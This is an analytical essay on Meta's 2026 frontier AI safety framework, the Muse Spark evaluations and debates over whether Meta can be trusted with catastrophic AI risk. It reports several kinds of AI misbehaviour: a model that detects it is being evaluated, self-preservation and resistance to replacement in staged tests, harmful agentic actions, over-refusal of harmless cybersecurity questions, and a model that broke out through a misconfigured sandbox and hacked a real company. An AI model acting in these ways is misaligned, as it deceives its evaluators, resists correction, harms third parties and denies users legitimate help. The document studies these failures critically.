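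Under the 2026 rules on hacking, testers start by giving the model simple security puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If its success rate in any category reaches 75 percent, Meta treats it as high risk until it has taken the harder tests. The test is sensitive, because a model that solves a puzzle on only 13 percent of attempts has about a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). A false alarm means some extra testing for Meta, a minor burden compared with missing a dangerous model.

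Meta's two frameworks cover an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible to bring about with existing tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta leaves harms that build up gradually to its other safety processes. Neither framework would have applied to the chatbot guidelines, so parents can't use a model's rating under them to judge companion chatbots.

### What changed in 2026

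| Threshold | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk: "Stop development" | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk: "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario but does not enable it: "Do not release" | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario: "Deploy with mitigations" |
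| Moderate | No significant uplift: "Release" | No substantial contribution: "Deploy" |

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model "uniquely" enabled a scenario only if the scenario would not happen without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected that the word was unclear. Read literally, it would mean that if two rival companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would count, because the scenario could happen with the other. Under the 2026 wording, a model need only be a material factor. Meta also changed one of its hacking scenarios from breaking into a fully patched network to breaking into a network with security typical of its kind. Both changes mean that a less capable model can now reach the high threshold.

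Meta has softened the wording of what it must do at each threshold, and its change log records the removal of "Stop" and "Do not release". The practical difference is smaller than the wording suggests. Even in 2025, Meta could release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate, and it still can't release one until it has put safeguards in place and checked that they work. At the critical threshold, Meta now allows development to continue if "catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels". It explains elsewhere that this means reducing the risk to moderate first, so work would probably still have to pause. But a rule labelled "Stop" is harder to argue with when a launch is due. Meta called the new version "more rigorous", which is true of the conditions that trigger the rules but doubtful for the actions they require.

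In the revised framework, Meta still promises to protect the weights of models at the critical threshold from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The high threshold has no such clause, so the exception applies only to the most dangerous models.

The 2025 version also let Meta lower a model's risk rating to high if the model could carry out a threat scenario but other barriers still prevented the catastrophe. Meta would do this by adding those barriers to the framework as new scenarios. This has some logic, because each scenario described only part of the path to disaster, but it also meant that Meta could change a threshold after a model had crossed it.

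In 2025, "a leadership team" decided whether to release a model. The new framework gives that decision to the chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and a director of alignment and risk who works under him. Naming the people responsible is progress, but Wang is also in charge of building the models. Employees can report a breach of the framework anonymously, though their reports go to Wang and the director as well as to Meta's internal governance staff.

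### Loss of control enters the rules

The 2025 framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Meta said it wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes and not on "a wide range of theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. Yann LeCun was still chief AI scientist, and the omission of loss of control fits his views, but there is no published evidence that he influenced it. Meta may also have focused on misuse because it was easier to test. Meta added loss of control five months after LeCun announced his departure. This is the clearest case of Meta's written policy on AI takeover changing along with its leadership's views.

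To assess the risk of losing control, Meta tests for two early failures: losing the ability to judge a model before release, and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards. It doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow. A model gets closer scrutiny if, for example, it can reliably finish software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or pursue a secret side task without doing its main task noticeably worse.

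The framework also gives example limits for bad behaviour by models that capable. A model should score at least 40 percent on MASK, which measures honesty under pressure, and at most 50 percent on Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions in staged situations. These limits are loose. Muse Spark scored 47.7 percent on Agentic Misalignment, just inside the limit, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

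Meta had been testing versions of Muse Spark throughout its development, so when it published the 50 percent limit, it probably knew roughly how the model behaved. That doesn't prove Meta chose the limit so that the model would pass, and the company calls the figures illustrative. Still, a pass is weak reassurance because Meta set the limit for its own model.

### What Meta tested in Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long. The company announced it with the model on 8 April, and the published version is dated 28 April.

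Meta's chemical and biological tests covered scientific knowledge, solving problems in laboratory work, using design software, and the practical obstacles that usually stop an attacker. On some tests of biology and laboratory work, Muse Spark scored well above human experts. Meta could not rule out that the unprotected model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario, and rated it "high risk" before safeguards.

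That admission is credible because it obliged Meta to do more work before releasing the model. The company trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. On BioTIER, a set of requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon, 98.0 percent of the system's replies were refusals or otherwise safe, compared with 95.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 59.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark easily passed the framework's example minimum of 80 percent, which drops to 40 percent when the user is trying to trick the model. The comparison with rivals slightly favors Meta, because it tested its own finished system but reached the others through developer interfaces, without any extra guardrails in their apps.

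Meta put off fully assessing whether Muse Spark could help a well-funded group create a new kind of biological weapon. It thought the model might pose similar risks in this area, but considered the other outcomes more relevant to a model available only inside its own products.

Muse Spark was weaker at hacking. It solved 65.4 percent of the puzzles in Cybench, a standard collection, compared with 93.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved none of ten complex attack scenarios. Meta rated the risk "moderate or lower". In its default mode, the finished assistant refused 30.3 percent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, compared with 11.0 percent for the bare model.

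Meta gave loss of control the same rating. It found that Muse Spark could not sustain the long, creative work needed to speed up AI research, and that the model did its main task noticeably worse when pursuing a hidden one. In staged tests, the model did show some tendency to preserve itself and resist replacement. The reassuring ratings for hacking and loss of control therefore rested heavily on what the model couldn't yet do, so they need to be reassessed with every new model.

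Meta judged the risk remaining after safeguards to be "moderate or lower" in all three areas and released the model. It also tested the assistant against its ordinary content policies but chose not to publish the figures, which could have provided evidence of whether the assistant now behaves properly with teenagers.

### A model that noticed the tests

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined Muse Spark before the model's report came out. It found "the highest rate of evaluation awareness they have observed to date", meaning that the model often recognised it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave differently with real users.

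In Meta's follow-up tests, 19.8 percent of Muse Spark's samples from public benchmarks included a suspicion that it was being evaluated, compared with only 2.0 percent from internal benchmarks. Meta found evidence that awareness of being evaluated had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three tested for dangerous capabilities or was used in the decision to launch.

The low figure for internal tests is somewhat reassuring, because Meta relied on those tests to measure dangerous abilities. But the figure misses any suspicions the model didn't voice. Meta acknowledged in a footnote that a sufficiently strategic model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and wrote, "We cannot rule out this possibility on the basis of behavioral evaluations alone". To its credit, Meta published Apollo's finding in the report's opening summary.

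### Muse Spark 1.1

Three months later Meta released a stronger version and, for the first time in the Muse series, let outside developers build it into their own software. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved (Cybench) | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100.0% | 95.0% |
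| Complex attack scenarios completed | 0.0% | 0.5% | 26.0% | 16.6% |
| Safe replies to dangerous biology requests (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 97.7% | 69.2% | 94.9% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 95.7% | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| Harmful actions in staged situations (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful attempts to trick the model (StrongREJECT v2) | 25.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |

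Meta again rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and this time it could not rule out a high rating for hacking. Its rating for loss of control stayed at "moderate or lower". With safeguards, Meta rated all three risks "moderate or lower" and released the model on that basis.

The most striking change is the fall in harmful actions from 47.7 to 1.1 percent. Meta may have trained the tendency out, which would be a real achievement in three months. But over the same period, the model's score rose from 29.3 to 55.1 on a test of situational awareness, which is roughly the ability to work out what circumstances it is in. A model that is better at this may also be better at recognizing staged situations, and may avoid harmful actions in them for that reason. The two scores alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

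Scores also depend on how Meta runs a test. In April it reported that attacks on the original Muse Spark succeeded 44.6 percent of the time on StrongREJECT, but in July it reported 25.2 percent for the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure also fell between the two reports, from 81.7 to 51.0 percent, so Meta evidently changed its method. Changing the method is legitimate, but comparing April's figure with July's would overstate the improvement.

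In the April report, Meta assumed that users had no access to the weights, so it did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model for harmful purposes. Muse Spark Open, a later version, gives users that access, and the framework requires different tests in such cases. Meta has since released a stronger model family. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes protections for agents built on it, and *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights.

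### A security test that reached a real company

In early August 2026 Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an outside testing company, for giving the model internet access. The model then found and exploited a weakness in a real company's systems.

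Mann, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* and reported that it had made changes inside the company's systems. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed the version. According to Reuters' account in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, the error was in the setup of the sandbox, the closed environment that should have contained the test.

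Irregular's mistake explains how the model got online, but not why nobody stopped the attack. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that Meta was the third major AI lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit that its agents had gone rogue. The article quoted the security specialist Katie Moussouris, who was surprised at "how long it took them to detect this kind of anomalous behavior". She was speaking of all three companies and thought they should have been watching their models in real time. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) of Delaware wrote to Zuckerberg to ask about containment, monitoring, and who at Meta authorises tests with weakened safeguards. Developers have good reason to run such tests, since safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, but the tests need the most secure surroundings.

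The incident is partly consistent with Meta's July report, in which Meta warned that, without safeguards, the model might be highly dangerous in hacking. The model was able to break into a real company although it had completed only 0.5 percent of the complex attack scenarios. A low score on such a test is poor evidence that a model can do no damage, because some real targets are much easier than a benchmark designed to challenge the best models.

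It is less clear how the incident bears on the loss-of-control rating. The model was taking part in a hacking exercise and didn't need to break out of its sandbox, because somebody had left it open. The framework discusses AI that gets past a company's boundaries, but lists it among emerging threats that Meta cannot yet measure well enough to set a threshold. The "moderate" rating for loss of control did not guarantee that Meta could contain the model.

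The Meta spokesperson promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts," but Meta does not appear to have published one by early December. Under its framework, Meta should also update a model's safety report after a major incident.

### Zuckerberg's account of the Muse delay

In mid-September, about a week after Meta launched its Muse agent, Zuckerberg wrote a post about safety. Kanchwala reports in *'Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities'* that Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed Muse for additional checks, that it worked with external evaluators, and that it put serving users ahead of AI that improves itself. He also argued that companies have their own reasons to be careful because they face heavy liability if their AI causes harm.

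The claim about outside evaluators is true. Apollo tested Muse Spark, the security company Gray Swan tested how easily hidden instructions could hijack it, and Irregular ran security tests. Apollo's finding was unwelcome, which suggests that at least some of these evaluators did more than approve what Meta showed them. The August incident shows that bringing in outsiders can also create risks.

Some evidence supports the claim about the delay. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep each user's agent separate from everything else. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported a flaw that could have let a user escape the virtual machine and reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta fixed the flaw before launch, so it did do serious security work, but the late rush suggests that the extra time was barely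 enough. Products run late for many reasons, and this evidence doesn't show how much of the delay was for safety.

Meta explained its precautions in some detail. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains how the agent works so that users can judge how far to trust it. Zuckerberg described separate agents that watch for hidden instructions and ask a person to approve logins and payments (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*). Nobody outside the company could yet check his promise that Meta would be unable to see users' information.

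In the same interview he again criticised laboratories that train more advanced models and hold them back. This is hard to reconcile with his company's framework, which requires Meta to hold back a model it cannot make safe. He may have meant only companies that keep powerful models for their own advantage, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model is being held back for safety or for profit.

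ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg thought each company should ensure its own technology was safe and distanced himself from calls for a joint slowdown. If each company is responsible for its own safety, it matters a great deal whether outsiders can check its work.

### Graders and auditors

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index. According to Longterm Wiki, the Winter 2025 edition found that Meta, like its main rivals, had no testable plan for keeping control of highly capable AI. Meta's framework of April 2026 came later and only partly addresses this criticism. Meta now has tests that could reveal that its controls are failing, but much of what it lists as a response is research it still has to do. The criticism applied to the whole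 industry, so it doesn't show that Meta was unusually careless.

Such an index relies mainly on what companies disclose, as do readers of Meta's reports. The admissions in those reports are good evidence, since Meta had little to gain by inventing a high-risk rating or a record level of test awareness, but its reassurances need more checking. Outsiders can repeat some tests on the public version, as Mock and colleagues did with simulated teenagers, but they need Meta's help to examine a model with its safeguards removed. Only someone with access to the company's records could find out whether Meta left bad results unpublished, whether managers overruled the testers, or how much computing power it devotes to self-improving AI.

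Under the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Meta and five other companies voluntarily committed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure Meta against. The August hacking incident would be a good place to begin, because Irregular and the company that was attacked should have their own records to compare with Meta's.

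## What the episodes are taken to prove about care

Until outside auditors report, people have to judge Meta's care mostly by what it has already done. The argument that leads from a flirtatious chatbot to the fate of humanity usually goes unstated. Written out, it has four steps:

1. Meta failed to prevent simple harms that it had good reason to foresee.
2. A company's conduct on simple risks predicts its conduct on harder ones.
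3. Meta's leaders denied the hardest risk, that people might lose control of AI.
4. So nobody should trust Meta with that risk.

This argument is about likelihood, like refusing to lend your car to someone who keeps denting their own. It can be good without being conclusive, and most of the disagreement is over how strong it is.

### Who argues this way

Few writers take all four steps in print, and the best-known pessimists hardly use Meta's record. The thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies to careful companies as well as careless ones. Lawfare quotes it as saying that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die.

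Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are bad at safety. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the book's website, argues that a company that looks incompetent at something outside its core business usually is. They point out that banks still require passwords full of symbols, although the man who wrote the official American advice to do so apologised for it in 2017. Their AI examples are Grok, the xAI chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", Microsoft's erratic chatbot Sydney, and OpenAI agents that outsiders tricked into leaking private emails. The page does not mention Galactica, the LLaMA leak or the chatbot guidelines. It discusses Meta only through LeCun's plan for submissive AI, which they say has too few specifics to criticise properly.

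Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, comes closer. He had joked that Meta's plan for aligning its AI was "Lol we're Meta". In *AI Companion Conditions* he wrote that the guidelines showed the company had worked out the details over 200 pages, and that "Every part of this was a decision." He would forgive a chatbot's occasional bad output, which would not "cause a catastrophic event or end the world", but he objected to a company discussing such rules at length and then accepting them. His post is about companion chatbots, though, and he does not use it to argue that Meta would lose control of a superintelligence. It also quotes Yudkowsky, who asked what Meta could possibly have been thinking.

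Others draw the larger conclusion from different evidence. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre pointed to AI models, including Meta's, that had recently hacked other companies, and asked what made Meta think "they — or anyone" could control something far more capable. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* based its argument on Facebook and Instagram, which Zuckerberg had also promoted as giving power to ordinary people. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a Meta competitor.

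Mowshowitz's readers had made a similar argument in 2023, before the guidelines became public. In the comments on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, his post about an argument between LeCun and Yudkowsky, several cited the damage they thought Facebook's recommendation system had done. One wrote that regulators play "whack-a-mole" with corporations, and that this has been survivable only because no corporate mistake has yet been existential.

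None of these writers relies on Galactica or the LLaMA leak. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that did discuss the leak, drew a much milder lesson. It told its newsletter readers that Meta had been attempting a gradual rollout, which it called a popular goal, and concluded that "we don't yet have good ways to share AI models securely." It suggested hiding an identifying mark in each copy, as film studios do with the copies they send to critics. The risk of being identified might have deterred whoever leaked LLaMA, and the mark might have exposed them afterwards, but it could not have brought the files back.

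### Three other readings

Some critics see the episodes as ordinary corporate negligence and want Congress or the courts to deal with it. Silverman's (2025) article on the guidelines, *Why Did Meta's AI Policy Let Chatbots Have 'Sensual' Conversations With Kids?*, has the subheading "Forget the AI apocalypse: chatbots are already wreaking havoc". EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* concludes that it does not, citing the chatbots' sexual conversations with minors and Meta's decision to hand risk assessments from people to AI. In *Meta's AI Companion Policy Is Outrageous*, Casey Mock (2025) predicted that Meta would truly change its policy only when the law required it. Meta's suspension of teenagers' access to AI characters five months later is some evidence against this, because no court had ordered it, though Meta was then days away from a trial over child safety.

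Some of these critics think talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Sarah Myers West, who helps run a research group critical of the technology industry, said of the warnings in 2023 that "A lot of this is more rhetoric than grounded analysis", according to the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). When people joked that tawdry chatbots had arrived before any superintelligence, Mowshowitz replied that the order of arrival is no evidence that the worse danger isn't coming. He is right about that, but the critics also worry that extinction will take up attention, such as a legislature's only hearing of the month, that could have gone to the safety of 13-year-olds.

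Defenders of openness think outrage punished useful research. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative* reported that critics panned Galactica for producing nonsense, "kind of like ChatGPT", and that LeCun had often seen Meta hold back technology for fear of lawsuits and a public backlash. In January 2023 he wrote that established companies releasing flawed demos had "less to gain and more to lose than cash-hungry startups". On this account, Meta was too timid before 2023 because of reactions like the one to Galactica. A pessimist might accept this history and still worry, because Meta's caution seems to have come largely from fear of embarrassment and weakened once a competitor got ahead.

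The equivalent defence of the LLaMA leak is that it did more good than harm. That may well be right, but nobody counted the benefits or the abuses. Meta also gave away a better model five months later, so the leak deserves credit or blame mainly for what happened during those months.

People can defend open-source AI without defending Meta. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told the Associated Press that Zuckerberg was right about open-source AI, which Lane thinks people will need to protect voting systems and benefits offices from AI hackers. But he added that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models, and that he hoped for as much competition as possible.

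Meta describes a series of mistakes and repairs. It paused the Galactica demo, deleted the passages on children from its chatbot guidelines and, as The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reported, stopped its chatbots discussing romance and self-harm with teenagers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) promised that as the company's AI became more capable, "our protections keep pace". Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed", so he gave Meta's independent directors a say over releases. But he controls the company, so he has a lot of influence over who those directors are.

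Meta did make corrections, but Markey objected that it had used the guidelines internally and did not change them until Reuters exposed them. The best counterexample is the dangerous product that Meta says it abandoned after its own tests in June 2025. Evidence of more cases like that would make Meta's reading much stronger.

### Whether small lapses predict large ones

Nobody appears to have studied whether AI companies that mishandle small risks go on to mishandle large ones, so people who claim that they do have to rely on argument.

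There are good reasons to doubt that a company with lax chatbot rules would also be lax about catastrophic risks. Meta places ordinary content safety outside its framework for catastrophic risks, so different tests and release rules apply to each. The incentives also differ. Meta stood to gain from lax rules for companion chatbots because looser ones are more entertaining. It gains almost nothing from a model that helps someone make nerve gas, and loses little when the model refuses.

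This defence works much less well for loss of control, because the ability that people fear, self-improvement, is one that companies also want. Zuckerberg himself wrote that any laboratory that does not let its AI improve itself will fall behind. Commercial pressure apparently loosened the rules for companions, and there would be even more pressure to loosen them for self-improving AI. Meta's conduct over chatbots is therefore a better guide to how it would handle self-improving AI than to how it would handle weapons.

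The same people also manage both kinds of risk. Zuckerberg influenced the companion policy, has the most power over how fast Meta develops superintelligence, and sets the size of the teams that might object. Roy Austin, Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, writes that he is "not a doomer". In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026) recalled that Zuckerberg's 2023 memo on efficiency called for a higher proportion of engineers and did not mention responsibility, ethics or rights. He thought the employees who survived the layoffs "undoubtedly got the message," but acknowledged that many people at Meta cared deeply about the work when he left.

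Austin's sharpest point is about what Meta means by alignment. Zuckerberg wants agents to share each person's goals and values, within legal and safety limits, and Austin asked what happens when a person values bullying or wants help oppressing others. He cited the guidelines, which let chatbots satisfy users who want an argument that Black people are less intelligent. On this point the guidelines do bear fairly directly on superintelligence, because both documents set out how far an AI should go along with its user.

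Yudkowsky and Soares add that a company that employs experts won't necessarily listen to them. Meta employed people who understood the danger of romantic chatbots. Two of them, Ravi Sinha and Antigone Davis, won part of the argument in early 2024, but other staff wanted a switch for parents and didn't get it.

LeCun and Zuckerberg have both offered self-interest as a reason to expect companies to be careful. Mowshowitz thought the companions were a mistake even for a company with no morals, because Meta had little to gain and a great deal to lose in reputation and in court. If he is right, Meta misjudged its own interest in an easy case, and self-interest looks like a weak safeguard in a hard one. If he is wrong and the rules did Meta little harm, self-interest gave it little reason to be more careful.

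The law doesn't clearly favour Meta's side of the argument either. State attorneys general could already sue over harm to children when Meta wrote the guidelines, but Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* noted that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep the promises in its first safety framework. It would be odd to expect a company to take more care where the law required less of it. The size of the danger might make the difference, though, since an engineer who isn't troubled by a tasteless chatbot may still take the risk of a pandemic seriously.

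### What the denial explains

Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023) moves within a few sentences from LeCun's opposition to licensing large training runs to the leak of LLaMA. Readers naturally infer that his opinion explains the leak. That explanation is somewhat plausible for LLaMA, but nothing published supports it for the chatbot rules.

Other companies provide a rough test: if denying existential risk caused lapses of this kind, companies whose leaders took the risk seriously should have avoided them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, as Platformer recalled. Ten years later the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and Altman, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.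 Their allegations are unproven, but nobody could blame the death on a chief executive who thought AI was harmless. Conversely, Myers West doubts the extinction threat but is among the industry's firmer critics.

Politics doesn't explain the rules much better. The Decoder noted that they fitted Meta's campaign against "woke AI", for which the company had hired a right-wing activist. That campaign might have influenced the passage on race, but no political constituency wants chatbots to romance eight-year-olds. The wish for more engaging chatbots, which employees described to Reuters, remains the most plausible explanation.

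So the denial mostly affects how people read the episodes. It also matters in its own right because LeCun's reassurance depended on forecasts of what companies would do. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him saying in 2023 that hard-to-control language models were "not the type of system that we are going to give agency to." In September 2026, after he had left, Meta launched its Muse agent, which is built on a language model. Although the launch broke no rule and involved no leak, it is more direct evidence against his reassurance than any of the three episodes.

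One commenter on Mowshowitz's 2023 post pointed out that saying there is no threat is different from saying that developers will see the threat and stop. The second claim depends on "how reliably institutions like Meta would stop building AI".

### After the change of position

By late 2026 Meta's leaders had stopped dismissing the risk, so the third step of the argument no longer holds in its original form. Anyone who counted LeCun's denial against the company has to count the change at least slightly in its favour, because neither denying the risk nor admitting it is evidence of carelessness if both are taken to prove it.

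How much credit Meta deserves depends on whether the new opinions change its decisions. Zuckerberg told Axios that he was more worried about centralisation than "about any of the specific risks others are talking about". In his August essay, he warned that any policy delaying American models by even a month could be dangerous. On biological weapons, he wanted laboratories to keep reducing the risk, but proposed changing strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Platformer objected that he never explained how this would work for a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Meta's written framework is stricter than the essay, since it requires safeguards before a high-risk model is released.

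Meta's staff disagree about how fast AI should be developed. Dawn Song, the company's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies who signed a July 2026 statement asking the American government to develop a framework for slowing AI down.

A pessimist can repair the argument by dropping the charge of denial and saying instead that Meta's leaders now see the danger and are building the technology anyway. This may be a stronger argument, but it applies to every company whose leaders have warned about superintelligence while trying to build it, not just Meta.

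### How far one lapse should shift a belief

A lapse is evidence of carelessness only to the extent that careless companies are more likely to commit it than careful ones. To use invented numbers, suppose that 50 AI companies are careless about their consumer products and 50 are careful. Suppose also that 60 percent of the careless companies would approve rules like Meta's on romance with children, and that 10 percent of the careful ones would do so through a serious failure of review.

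| | Careless about products | Careful about products |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 50 | 50 |
| Approve such rules | 30 | 5 |
| Of those, also careless about catastrophic risks | 21 | 2 |

Of the 35 companies that approve the rules, 30 are careless about their products. Learning that a company approved this one document should therefore raise the chance that it is careless from 50 to 86 percent.

The last row covers catastrophic risks, on the assumption that 70 percent of companies careless about products are also careless about these risks, compared with 40 percent of other companies. Before anyone knows about the rules, the chance that a given company is careless about catastrophe is 55 percent. Afterwards it is 23 out of 35, or 66 percent. The same evidence nearly settled the question about products, but it raised the probability of carelessness about catastrophe by only 11 points. The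 increase would be larger if the two kinds of carelessness were more closely linked, and zero if they were unrelated.

Galactica would shift the belief less. If 80 percent of careless companies and 50 percent of careful ones would launch such a demo, the launch raises the chance of carelessness about products from 50 to 62 percent, because plenty of decent research teams might have made the same mistake. Someone who already thinks 95 percent of companies are careless would also move only to about 99 percent after reading the guidelines, so Yudkowsky and Soares lose little by leaving Meta's episodes out.

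The number for careful companies is the hardest to estimate, because the public sees only what gets out. Reuters could report on Meta's rules because Meta had written them down. Mowshowitz wished he could see the equivalent document from xAI, whose AI companions he considered scummy, and he warned against punishing Meta for "writing things down and creating clarity". Careful companies probably write more down, and any 200-page document will contain something that looks bad by itself. These are reasons to discount an embarrassing sentence somewhat, but they don't excuse a rule about flirting with children that several departments approved.

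### Meta, its rivals and the problem itself

Much of what people hold against Meta is true of its competitors. The August hacking incident was the third of its kind in a few weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Three such incidents at three companies suggest that the industry's containment methods are poor, but give little reason to rank Meta below the others. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today", as quoted by Futurism.

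The chatbot guidelines are different because they record what Meta's own reviewers thought acceptable. They can be used to judge Meta's standards in 2025, but they don't show that those standards were the worst in the industry, because no comparable document from a rival is public.

None of this shows whether alignment is hard. A chatbot that followed the guidelines and flirted with a child was doing what its makers had allowed, so the fault was their decision to allow it. Grok is a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares because, by their account, Elon Musk asked for a truth-seeking AI and got something else. Galactica is slightly relevant, since its developers tried to stop it inventing references and found that the fix also removed most of the correct ones. But a model from 2022 is very weak evidence of what engineers can do now.

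A company's care matters most if alignment is difficult but possible. If alignment is easy, even a careless developer may manage it. If it is impossible with current techniques, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the only careful choice is not to build superintelligence, and they would object just as strongly to a developer with a spotless record.
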